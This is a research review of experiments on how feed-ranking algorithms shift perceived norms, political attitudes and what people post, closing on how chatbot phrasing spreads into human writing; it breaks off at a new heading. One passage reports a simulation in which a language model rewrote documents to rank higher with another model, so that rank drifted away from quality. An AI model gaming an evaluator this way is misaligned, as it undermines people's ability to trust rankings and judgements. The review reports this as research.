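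One referee asked why the researchers had not corrected for the large number of tests, since some differences will look significant by chance. They replied that they would count a significant result as support for a main hypothesis only if it went in the predicted direction, and as evidence against it if it went the other way. By this rule, the findings on toxic posts count against the hypothesis that engagement-based ranking makes toxicity seem more normal. The researchers corrected only the exploratory results. The fall of about 5 points in perceived approval appeared both before and after the election, so it is less likely to be due to chance than an isolated result with a p-value of 0.03.

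Another referee wondered whether the diversified feed had removed too little IME content to change beliefs about how common it was. The researchers compared participants whose feeds had lost more of this content with those whose feeds had lost less. The two groups' accuracy did not differ detectably, but the amounts removed differed by only about 2.5 percentage points. In the invented example at the start of this section, ranking raised the share of IME content by 14 points. A much stronger change to feeds could still have an effect that this experiment could not detect.

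### Enjoyment and engagement

After the election, participants with the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than those with the engagement-based feed. Weekly logins did not differ detectably between the feeds. Brady argues that platforms may therefore have less to lose from reducing divisive content than they assume. The enjoyment ratings are better evidence for this than the logins, because the researchers had told everyone to log in twice a day.

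Of the 1,834 participants who opened their assigned feed, 1,475 completed the study. The dropout rate was 21.8 per cent with the chronological feed, 19.7 per cent with the engagement-based feed and 17.2 per cent with the diversified one. A referee worried that this uneven dropout might bias the comparisons. The differences in dropout were small enough to be due to chance, and the main conclusions held when the researchers included people who had taken part in fewer weeks.

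The engagement-based feed did not make participants more likely to like, share or post IME or toxic content. In one additional analysis, their engagement with toxic posts was 1.56 percentage points lower than the chronological group's. Kellogg Insight reports that hardly anyone in the study engaged with such content. A small minority of users wrote and promoted most of it, and the ranking spread it to everyone else.

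At a referee's request, the researchers calculated which effects they could rule out. For most kinds of content, these were falls in the likelihood of engagement of more than about 50 to 70 per cent and rises of more than about 100 to 175 per cent. These limits are so wide that the feed could have increased some kinds of engagement by half without the experiment detecting it. The result is therefore weak evidence that perceived norms do not affect behaviour, though it does make a large and immediate effect unlikely.

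### From a changed perception to a changed norm

These experiments show that ranking can change perceived norms, but that the direction is hard to predict from the content of the feed. More hostile posts made political opponents seem more hostile but made toxic language seem less acceptable. The norm itself would change only if many members of the same group changed what they expect of one another and acted on it, which neither the simulated site nor the Bluesky experiment has shown.

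The closest evidence is that participants' own approval of toxic posts fell by about 4 points with the engagement-based feed, almost as much as their estimate of other people's approval. A referee had warned before the experiment began that this might happen. If a feed changes both what people approve of and what they think others approve of, it can alter a norm without creating a misperception. Participants may also have based their guesses about others on their own feelings, in which case the two answers are not separate evidence. But if the same change occurred in everyone on Bluesky, a feed that displayed more toxic posts would have increased actual disapproval of them.

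An experiment of this kind could hardly produce such a change. The 2,000 participants were scattered among the more than 5 million registered users Bluesky had in February 2024. Most of the people whose reactions participants saw were using other feeds and had no reason to change their expectations. To find out whether a ranking can create a norm, researchers would have to assign different feeds to whole communities and track what members expect, post and criticise.

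Posts on Bluesky did change during these months, partly because large numbers of new users joined, many of them from X, for reasons unrelated to the experiment. The researchers analysed posts by 2,862 users outside the study and found that those who had joined after 1 September 2024 expressed more moral outrage than earlier members, with average scores of 0.269 and 0.244 on a scale from 0 to 1. Toxicity was almost identical in the two groups. Without a control group, researchers following the platform over time could easily have mistaken the effect of these arrivals for an effect of the algorithm.

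## How feeds change political attitudes and whom people follow

A feed can change people's own political views as well as their beliefs about others. It can also influence which accounts they follow, and therefore whose behaviour they continue to see. Most experiments on feeds have measured only attitudes, and their results seem to conflict. One experiment on X, which measured both attitudes and follows, suggests a way to reconcile these results.

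### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between "Following", a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed, and "For you", X's ranked feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could therefore run the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, published in *Nature*, without X's cooperation. They paid active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer, and 4,965 completed the study. About 85 per cent reported using the assigned feed always or most of the time.

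Before the experiment, 76 per cent of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default. Random assignment therefore switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others, while the rest kept the feed they had.

| At the end of the experiment | Stayed chronological | Algorithm switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican issues as a share of policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
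| Considered the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had no positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved political views to the right. People gave 4.7 percentage points more of their priorities to issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to reject the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Party identification and affective polarisation, meaning dislike of the other party compared with one's own, did not change detectably.

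Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. A full reversal of the shift would have lowered the index by about 0.12, but the index rose by 0.017, with an interval, calculated from the published p-value, of about −0.03 to 0.06. This part of the experiment had three times as many participants, so the lack of a reversal is better established than the size of the original shift.

After seven weeks, people new to the algorithm gave much the same answers as those who had used it all along. This could happen if the algorithm's influence builds up within weeks and then lasts. But the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so the similarity could also be a coincidence. The shift seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

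### How a follow outlasts the algorithm

Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic feed and 14.6 per cent of the chronological one, while the share of liberal posts differed less, at 33.0 and 32.0 per cent. Posts from political activists made up 27.3 per cent of the algorithmic feed and 21.5 per cent of the chronological one, while posts from news organisations made up 11.3 and 26.7 per cent. The average post in the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes as the average post in the chronological feed.

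Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content years before Elon Musk bought the company. The lean may therefore have come from what users engaged with, without anyone choosing it. Their experiment cannot confirm this, and they note that such effects also depend on an owner's preferences.

They explain the lack of a reversal as follows:

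1. The algorithmic feed shows a user posts by activists she does not follow.
2. She follows some of them.
3. Their posts now appear in her chronological feed too, because it contains posts from every account she follows.
4. When she switches the algorithm off, she keeps following them and goes on seeing their posts.

The researchers used the public follow lists of 2,387 participants to check the second step. Switching the algorithm on increased follows of conservative activists, but not of liberal accounts or news outlets. To check the third step, they looked at what participants would have seen in a chronological feed. For those with the algorithm switched on, that feed contained 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts, which implies a rise from about 15 to 24 per cent.

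When a recommendation on X leads someone to follow an account, it affects later recommendations and later training data, because X draws candidate posts partly from followed accounts. This effect can continue even if the company replaces the model that made the recommendation. A chronological feed is therefore not a neutral baseline. Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranked timeline with recent posts from the accounts the same people followed, but ranking may already have influenced which accounts those were. Such comparisons could miss part of the algorithm's influence.

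The evidence for the mechanism comes from few people. Among users who began with the chronological feed and shared their follow lists, 32 of the 270 whose algorithm was switched on followed a conservative account, compared with 23 of the 286 who stayed on the chronological feed. Views of Zelensky shifted by twice as many percentage points as the share of users following a conservative account, so the new followers of these accounts are unlikely to account for the whole change in attitudes. Some of that change probably came directly from posts in the feed.

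Another possible reason for the asymmetry is that people who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news, and so might react differently to the same posts. Reweighting the two groups to match on such characteristics did not change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could still matter.

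Nature Asia's *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) reports that the effects persist after users return to a chronological feed, but the experiment did not test this directly. The participants whose views changed used the algorithmic feed until the final survey. The researchers inferred persistence from a different group, who had used the algorithmic feed before the experiment and whose views did not change when they were switched to the chronological one. A direct test would switch users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one and back, and survey them after each switch.

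### Whether this explains the Meta experiments

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* that these users spent much less time on both platforms over three months. They saw more political posts and more content from untrustworthy sources, and those on Facebook saw less uncivil content. Their political knowledge, polarisation and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

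Another experiment from the same project kept the ranking but demoted posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) report that this reduced the share of such posts from 53.7 to 36.2 per cent among 23,377 users. After up to three months, none of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Users engaged more often with the like-minded posts they still saw.

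Gauthier and colleagues argue that their asymmetry helps explain these results. Meta's participants had already used ranked feeds, so the experiments resembled the half of the X experiment that found no effect. This explanation fits the chronological-feed experiment well. Facebook also recommends friends, pages and groups, and Messing suggests in a letter to *Science* that these recommendations may polarise people's networks. Switching to a chronological feed would leave those networks in place.

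The explanation fits the second Meta experiment less well. If posts from followed accounts kept people's attitudes stable, cutting like-minded posts by a third should have changed those attitudes at least a little. Nyhan and colleagues also found no sign that the effect depended on how long people had been on Facebook. The cut may have been too small or too short, or attitudes may last without constant reinforcement.

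Facebook may also have less influence on politics. Political posts made up 6.9 per cent of what its median user saw, compared with nearly half of the chronological feed on X. The two studies classified posts differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Switching on Facebook's algorithm might therefore have had no effect either. Nyhan and colleagues call for experiments with new users, which could settle the question. They also warn that adding like-minded posts might polarise people more than removing them depolarises people, but they did not test this because of ethical concerns.

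Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Facebook also changed its algorithm during the study, making temporary emergency changes after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. For part of the study, Guess and colleagues were therefore comparing the chronological feed with an algorithm that restricted misinformation more than usual. This most directly affects their findings about untrustworthy content, but it could also have hidden an effect on attitudes.

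Affective polarisation did not change on either company's platforms, but it did change when researchers altered particular kinds of posts.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 X users. A language model scored each political post for eight signs of antidemocratic attitudes or partisan animosity, such as support for political violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of these signs. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw before the intervention.

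Each person took part in one of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. After three days without changes to the feed, the extension either moved hostile posts far down the feed or added more of them for a week. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a thermometer from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
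| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Anger while scrolling, on a 100-point scale | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |

The effects on warmth were similar for Democrats and Republicans. Both confidence intervals came close to zero, but the two experiments shifted warmth in opposite directions, as would be expected if the effect were real. Three quarters of participants said they noticed no impact on their experience, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

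The average participant saw 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile. Adding roughly four hostile posts a day cooled feelings about as much as removing 15 warmed them. Adding hostile posts may therefore have more effect per post than removing them, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm this.

The changes in emotion did not show up in the survey after the experiment. It is also unclear how long the effects on attitudes last, according to outside comments that Science Media Centre Spain collected. The participants all used X in a desktop browser during a tense election campaign, so other users might react less strongly.

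### Five algorithms for six months

A larger experiment tested whether such effects hold up over time. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) invited researchers to propose better ranking algorithms. They chose three entries through a reviewed competition and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied one of the five algorithms, or none, to the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people:

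- The first raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning.
- The second did the same and also lowered insults, outrage and attacks on people's identity.
- The third replaced some political posts with ones that defied stereotypes, for example by showing liberals who took conservative positions.
- The fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
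- The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets with varied political leanings, on topics that matched the user's interests.

Across all five algorithms, an index of affective polarisation fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own. Each algorithm was estimated to reduce polarisation, but only the second and fifth had individually significant effects, of 0.042 and 0.044 standard deviations.

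Stray and colleagues preregistered ten main outcomes, and three changed significantly. Ten tests at the usual 5 per cent level would produce half a false positive on average by chance alone, so chance is unlikely to explain all three. The polarisation result is the least secure, because it met only the 5 per cent level while the other two met stricter ones. Far fewer people answered the last survey (3,739) than the first (16,823), although the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between the algorithms.

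The changes slightly reduced reports of positive experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of the added news and the posts that defied stereotypes. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. X's own ranking therefore did not maximise the time these users spent on it, and a platform can make its feed less polarising without losing its audience.

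### A controlled test with three-post feeds

Laboratory experiments give researchers more control but resemble real use less. In *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024) first had 497 Americans vote on 72 short arguments about six topics. They then asked 995 others for their beliefs on each topic, showed them three of the arguments, and asked again. Half the topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The other half were forecasts that later proved true or false, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record.

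The researchers compared five ways of choosing the three posts. Personalised engagement-based ranking chose the posts that the participant's own political side had upvoted most, and another version chose those with the most votes of any kind. A bridging algorithm chose posts with balanced approval from both sides. "Intelligence-based" ranking chose posts that opponents liked and the participant's own side tended to pass over, because these might contain inconvenient facts. The fifth method chose posts at random.

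To compare the methods, the researchers repeatedly drew groups of 100 participants from each condition and calculated how often one group's result was better than another's:

| Compared with | Bridging gave more consensus | Intelligence-based ranking gave more accurate group forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised engagement | 65% | 60% |
| Engagement of any kind | 38% | 17% |
| Random choice | 35% | 67% |
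| The other alternative algorithm | 33% | 57% |

On average, personalised engagement-based ranking led to less consensus and less accurate beliefs than any other method, yet participants found its posts the most insightful. The conclusion is the same in the version for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. The evidence for the alternatives is weaker, since randomly chosen posts produced more consensus than bridging did. Only three questions had a correct answer, and results varied widely between topics, so different questions could have changed the order of the methods.

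The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) concludes that small changes to algorithms can have large effects. This conclusion depends on comparing group averages. The average answer of 100 people varies about a tenth as much as individual answers, so a difference looks about ten times as large when divided by the variation between groups instead of between individuals. The effects in this experiment are therefore not directly comparable with those on real platforms, and may be no larger for each person.

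### What such small averages mean

If attitudes follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.027 standard deviations means that a random person with one of the new algorithms would be less polarised than a random person without one 50.8 per cent of the time. For the 0.12 shift on X, the equivalent figure is 53.4 per cent, so in neither case could anyone tell from one person's views which feed that person had used.

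Averages also don't show how a change is distributed. A narrowing of 1.5 degrees could mean that everyone moved by 1.5 degrees or that one person in twenty moved by 30. Piccardi and colleagues equate their effects with about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation, and Stray and colleagues equate theirs with two and a half years. These comparisons help convey the size of the effects, but they don't show how long the effects would last without the altered feed.

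Small shifts matter more for norms if many people are close to a threshold. Suppose people stop speaking to supporters of the other party once their dislike passes a certain level. If that level is in the middle of the bell curve of dislike, a shift of 0.027 standard deviations moves about 11 people in 1,000 across it. The same shift moves only one or two if the level is two standard deviations from the middle. Nyhan and colleagues report that 231 million people in the United States used Facebook each month in late 2020. If the effect held for all of them, 11 in 1,000 would be about 2.5 million people.

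*Social influence and political mobilization* shows how even smaller effects can add up. It reports an experiment that randomised messages encouraging 61 million Facebook users to vote in 2010. The messages led about 60,000 more people to vote, or one for every thousand users in the experiment. Another 280,000 people voted because a close friend had received a message, so an analysis of the recipients alone would have missed more than four fifths of the effect.

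### When everyone's feed changes

Most experiments on feeds do look at recipients alone. Let Y(a, b) be the average attitude of users whose own feed uses algorithm a while everyone else's uses b. An experiment on a small number of individuals measures

Y(new, old) − Y(old, old)

but a company or regulator deciding whether to change the platform needs to know

Y(new, new) − Y(old, old)

The second difference equals the first plus Y(new, new) − Y(new, old), the effect on a user of changing everybody else's feed. The experiment does not estimate this effect, although social norms depend heavily on it. Stray and colleagues expect it to reduce polarisation further, because less polarised users share less polarising posts and because people who post professionally would adapt. Kevin Munger argues on the blog Never Met a Science that audience feedback to people who post is by far the largest effect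 of social media. Changing everybody else's feed could also increase polarisation, for instance if posters learned to make hostile content that the new algorithm classed as constructive.

Treating more people strengthens the spillovers into the control group that also distort A/B tests, so it does not solve the problem by itself. If half of a platform's users got the new algorithm, neither group would show what happens when everyone has it or when nobody does.

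Companies can draw the wrong conclusion from accurate experimental results. In *More on experimental equilibrium effects* (2023), a former employee of a social media company recalls an internal report that described ranking as provably good. The report relied on an experiment that turned ranking off for a small share of users for a few weeks, after which they spent less time on the platform and scrolled past more posts. But those users had chosen whom to follow while ranking was on, and the people they followed were still posting for a ranked audience. The experiment showed what happens when a few people lose ranking on a platform that depends on it, and the results may be quite different on a platform where nobody ever had it.

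## How people who post adapt to what ranking rewards

People who post can see how many likes, replies and shares each post gets, which depends partly on how widely the platform distributed it. If they then write more of what did well, the platform will have different posts to rank next month, even if no reader's views have changed.

### Ranking as a selection environment

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, describes engagement-based ranking as a "selection environment" in which people who post learn which messages spread, and the supply of messages available to everyone gradually changes. The article is a commentary that argues for this effect on supply but doesn't measure it. The experiments it starts from, by Guess and colleagues on Facebook and Instagram and by Gauthier and colleagues on X, measured effects on readers.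 In Clementson's view, selection explains how mixed findings on short-term persuasion can coexist with serious risks to the information supply as a whole.

A small example shows how quickly selection could work. Suppose a political page publishes equal numbers of positive and negative posts. Each month, its staff divide the next month's posts between the two kinds in proportion to the shares that each kind received. If a negative post gets w times as many shares as a positive one, then

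negative-to-positive ratio next month = w × ratio this month

Negative posts pass 80 per cent of the total after 15 months when w = 1.1, and after four months when w = 1.5. Readers' tastes stay the same throughout, and the staff need not decide to make the page negative.

Creators can also stop posting. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) sets out an economic model in which a platform uses exposure to influence what independent creators produce. In this model, only creators above a certain threshold are viable, and the threshold rises when some of the relevant information is private. Whole categories of content can then disappear from the platform.

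*CHASE* (2026) describes a simulation in which one language model repeatedly rewrote documents to rank higher with a second model, while a third judged their quality. Across six subject areas, the features that helped a document rank well became less closely connected with its quality, even though the ranking model was never retrained. People have aims besides rank, so they would probably adapt less single-mindedly than these simulated writers.

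### What likes teach people to write

The most detailed evidence on this kind of learning concerns moral outrage. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) draws on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Half of the users had tweeted about a contested Supreme Court nomination, and the other half about an airline passenger whom staff had injured while removing him from a plane. Software labelled a tweet as outraged if it expressed anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral violation and either blamed someone or called for punishment.

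Twitter users expressed 2 to 3 per cent more outrage on their next day of tweeting after their outraged tweets received twice the usual number of likes and shares. This estimate accounts for how much they tweeted, how much outrage they had expressed in the past week and how much feedback their other tweets received. The effect was smaller for people who had used Twitter for longer, possibly because they had already learned what their followers liked.

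Brady and colleagues could not tell from the tweets alone whether likes caused the change, so they also ran two experiments, each with 120 people, on a simulated version of Twitter. Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets from their supposed new network. One group saw nine outraged tweets among the 12, and the other saw none. In each of 30 rounds, participants then chose an outraged or a neutral tweet to post and saw how many likes it got.

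In the first round of the first experiment, before anyone had received a like, people who had seen the outraged feed chose an outraged tweet by odds of about five to one. Those who had seen the neutral feed chose a neutral tweet by odds of 1.7 to one. Outraged tweets earned more likes in this experiment, and both groups chose more of them as the rounds went on. In the second experiment, neutral tweets earned more likes for the group with the neutral feed, and that group learned to post more of them. People therefore learned to post whatever earned likes. The researchers gave them an incentive to collect likes and told them to work out what the network preferred, so the experiments are better evidence that people can learn this way than of how strongly likes motivate them in ordinary life.

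The group with the outraged feed relied less on likes, perhaps because they had already learned from the feed what to post. If the same is true on real platforms, outrage could stay common for some time after a platform stopped rewarding it, because newcomers would copy what they saw.

Feedback can also encourage behaviour that a community wants. Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan (2024), in *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?*, used 11 million Reddit posts to compare users who had received many upvotes or a paid award with similar users who had not. Those who received this feedback then posted 2 per cent more often per day, their posts scored 57 per cent higher, and 2 per cent fewer of their posts were removed per day. Among highly upvoted users, newcomers changed the most. Because the score is a count of votes, the increase shows that these users' posts became more popular, not necessarily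 better.

Matching similar users cannot rule out hidden differences between them. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) reports a field experiment that avoided this problem by showing some Twitter users' posts to more people. The extra exposure raised engagement on average, but users' responses to it varied substantially. A small average effect, such as the 2 to 3 per cent for outrage, could therefore hide a minority of users who respond strongly.

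Money gives authors another reason to adapt to ranking. Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, said that about half of all spam replies came from people gaming X's revenue-sharing scheme for creators, according to PPC Land. X stopped paying for replies and based payments on views by paying subscribers instead. TechRepublic's *X Cuts Clickbait Payouts and Exposes a Creator Program Problem* (2026) reports that in April the company also cut payments for clickbait, which its own scheme had helped to reward. By August, X had decided to replace the scheme, according to Renascence's *X Scraps Ad Revenue Sharing for 'Original Content Rewards'* (2026). People at X intervened only after authors had adapted to each version of the reward.

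### Writing like the comments on display

People who post also learn from other people's successful posts. In the summer of 2016, Facebook tested whether the order of the comments under a post affects what readers write. Berry and Taylor (2017), in *Discussion quality diffuses in the digital public square*, describe how the company randomly assigned 45.4 million viewer-post pairs to a default comment order, either newest first or ranked by social feedback such as likes. Professional raters had judged a sample of 100,000 comments by whether they contributed to the discussion, and software trained on these ratings scored the comments in the test.

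Ranking by feedback raised the average predicted quality of the top comments from 0.2 to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. Viewers then wrote comments that were 50 per cent more likely to be of high quality. They wrote about as many comments as before, and the improvement appeared both among people whose earlier comments had been poor and among those whose had been good. The ranking therefore seems to have changed how people wrote without driving the weaker writers away.

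Berry and Taylor attribute this to a norm, because the top comments show readers what people usually write there. They did not ask people what they expected of others, so simple imitation could also explain the result. Many Facebook comments contain only a friend's name, which alerts that friend to the post, and the software tended to score these as low quality. Seeing several such comments may just remind a reader to tag a friend too.

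Ranking by feedback had a good effect here, probably because few people like a comment that only names a stranger. About a year and a half later, Facebook changed its main feed to give much more weight to comments than to likes.

### What parties and publishers told Facebook

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would promote "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used internal documents to describe the point system behind the change. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction such as the angry emoji 5, and a significant comment 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people involved were connected.

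That autumn, Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive material was spreading best. His example was a list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying. It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people who criticised BuzzFeed for publishing it. If Facebook had counted every comment as significant, the comments alone would have been worth as much as 480,000 likes, before any multipliers. Posts about self-care and animals had trouble spreading. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

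Political parties also told Facebook's researchers that they had adapted to its ranking algorithm. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even split of positive and negative to 80 per cent negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

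The Spanish parties' answer resembles the prisoner's dilemma that Bicchieri uses to explain norms. A party may prefer that everyone campaign civilly, but once it expects its rivals to attack, it only loses attention by holding back. On this reading, attacks can spread even if no party believes that others expect it to attack. The norm of restraint depends on parties expecting their rivals to hold back, so the ranking only has to weaken that expectation for attacks to spread.

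These reports came from people with reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic, for example, had fallen by 13 per cent in the first half of 2018. Stars and Stripes (2021), in an article from the Washington Post, describes an outside analysis of Polish parties' official pages that supports only part of these reports. Negative posts were more likely to be shared widely after 2018 than before, so the incentive to post them seems real. But Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had already turned more negative in 2015, after it lost an election, and the governing Law and Justice party's main page became more positive after 2018. The analysis left out unofficial pages, where much of the fighting took place. It also cannot confirm or refute the figure of 80 per cent, because Facebook's report did not name the party that had moved to it.

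The evidence from Spain has a similar weakness. Hagey and Horwitz cite research that found insults and threats on public pages about social and political issues rose by 43 per cent in 15 months. That period began in autumn 2017, before Facebook changed its ranking, and the clashes over Catalan independence that autumn could explain much of the rise.

Facebook replied that a ranking change had not caused the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades. That may be true, but the parties' claim was only about their own posts. The company's own data scientists took the complaints seriously. In spring 2020, Facebook reduced the boost it gave to civic and health posts that people were likely to pass on through long chains of shares. Zuckerberg was open to testing the change more widely but, according to an internal memo, would not launch it if it materially reduced the interactions that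 the 2018 change was meant to promote. By October 2020, Facebook had also cut the weight of an angry reaction from five to zero. A year later, the far-right Confederation party, which had more Facebook followers than any other Polish party, said it had not noticed much difference.

### Words chosen to get past a filter

On TikTok and other platforms, many people write "unalive" instead of "kill" or "suicide" because they believe automated moderation removes posts containing those words or shows them to fewer people. Some also use "unalive" in conversation, where no filter applies.

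People who replace "suicide" with a word like "unalive" rarely find out whether they need to, because someone who always uses the substitute never sees how the same post would have done with the original word. If a post with "unalive" does well, the substitute seems to have worked, and if one with "suicide" does badly, the author may blame the word, although most posts do badly for other reasons.

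Replacing a word with a substitute becomes a social norm when users expect one another to avoid the original and warn or correct anyone who writes it. Bicchieri's definition refers only to what people expect of each other, so a norm can exist whatever the platform's actual rules are, and even a false belief about an algorithm can create one. Such a belief could also become true because people act on it. If careful users all switched to the substitute, a larger share of posts still containing the original might break the rules, and a moderation system retrained on those posts could start to treat the word as a warning sign.

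Beliefs about algorithms do not always change what people do. Shim and Jhaver (2026), in *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?*, asked 584 content creators how they would deal with a hateful comment. Creators thought replying would help them most with the recommendation algorithm, but this belief did not predict whether they were willing to reply. Their choices were instead predicted by how safe they expected to feel and how they thought they would look to their audience.

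The difference may arise because changing one word takes little effort, while answering a hateful comment takes time and can provoke more abuse. The survey also relied on what creators said they would do in an imagined case, and some may not have wanted to admit, even to themselves, that they write for an algorithm.

### Measuring a change in supply

Experiments that change the feeds of only some readers can find little effect even where ranking has changed what people post, because both groups' feeds draw on the same posts. Suppose 16 per cent of all posts are hostile and the ranking raises their share of the feed to 30 per cent. A few readers who switch to a neutral feed would see 16 per cent. If everyone switched, hostile posts would lose their advantage, people might write fewer of them, and the share might fall to 10 per cent. The experiment would measure a fall of 14 points, but the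 full effect would be 20.

Even a very large experiment may have little effect on the people who post. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) replaced recommendations with randomly chosen posts for two million users of an Indian video platform, who then saw 27 per cent fewer toxic posts over a month. These users were only 1 per cent of the platform's total. If they accounted for 1 per cent of views, a typical author of toxic posts would have lost about 0.3 per cent of their audience, too little to notice. Kalra treats this as a strength, because creators' incentives stayed the same and the experiment could isolate what users wanted. Munger considers the same feature of the Meta experiments a basic limitation, because even a study on that scale could not change how audiences influence the people who post.

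Researchers could measure the effect by randomising authors. Mummalaneni and colleagues changed how much exposure people received, but a test of selection would change which posts earned it. For example, a platform could stop counting angry replies when scoring posts by half of the authors, and apply those scores for every reader. After several months, researchers would compare what the two groups wrote. The comparison would miss some of the effect, because authors in one group could copy successful posts by the other.

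An experiment that randomised whole communities would include that copying. Berry and Taylor distinguish how well a ranking works on a given set of comments from how it changes the comments people write. They designed their test to exclude the second effect by letting different viewers of the same post see comments in different orders. To measure that effect, a platform would give everyone in a community the same ranking and then assess everything members wrote, including posts that hardly anyone saw.

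Companies already introduce some ranking changes in one country before another. Facebook was making such changes in countries including Ethiopia and Myanmar when its staff proposed extending them in 2020. If it had picked the first countries at random, the others could have served as a control group, since people there would still have been writing for the old ranking.

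## How chatbots feed their habits back into human language and judgement

Unlike a recommender, which can only order things that someone has already made, a chatbot writes something new each time, often when a person is looking for a way to express a half-formed idea. Liapis and Panagopoulos count this among the features that separate chatbots from print, dictionaries and search engines. Another is that a few models serve very large numbers of people. When people choose among suggestions from the same few models instead of finding their own wording, their writing can become more alike even if none of them has read the others' work.

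People already use chatbots for a good deal of public writing. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite estimates that authors used language models, the systems behind chatbots, on at least 13.5 per cent of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. By the end of that year, United Nations writers were using them for about 14 per cent of the text in the organisation's press releases. These figures don't show whether people keep the chatbots' habits when they write, speak or judge on their own.

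### From a suggestion to a marking guide

Liapis and Panagopoulos divide the process into generation, selection, uptake and persistence. In an example with invented figures, teachers at a school adopt a chatbot's phrases for describing good work. At first, 5 per cent of their comments contain one of these phrases, "shows a nuanced understanding".

- Generation: the chatbot includes the phrase in 40 per cent of the comments it drafts.
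- Selection: teachers delete wording they consider unsuitable, but they have no objection to this phrase.
- Uptake: teachers use the chatbot's drafts for a quarter of their comments.
- Persistence: for the other three quarters, they reuse comments from the previous term.

The share of comments with the phrase then develops as follows:

share next term = 0.75 × share this term + 0.25 × 40%

The share of comments containing the phrase rises from 5 to about 14 per cent after one term, 20 per cent after two and 25 per cent after three, and approaches 40 per cent in the long run. If the teachers gave up the chatbot after three terms, the phrase would stay in a quarter of their comments, because they would go on copying from their own files. If they had instead written three quarters of their comments afresh in their old style, the share would have stayed at 14 per cent and fallen back to 5 as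 soon as they gave up the chatbot.

The model also needs a baseline, the share the phrase would have reached if nobody had taken anything from a chatbot. Suppose the phrase went from 5 to 8 per cent of comments at similar schools without chatbots over the same three terms, perhaps because an exam board had started to use it. If it appeared in 25 per cent of this school's comments, a researcher should attribute only 17 points to the chatbot. But if the chatbot used the phrase in exactly 5 per cent of its drafts, the phrase's frequency would not change, and researchers would need records of where the text came from to discover that a machine was now writing a quarter of the comments.

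Once the phrase is in the school's marking guide, it persists until someone revises the guide. Liapis and Panagopoulos therefore expect adoption by schools, journals and public offices to matter more than adoption by individuals. The companies that build the models also influence which phrases spread, because a phrase that the models never produce cannot spread by this route.

### ChatGPT's words in unscripted speech

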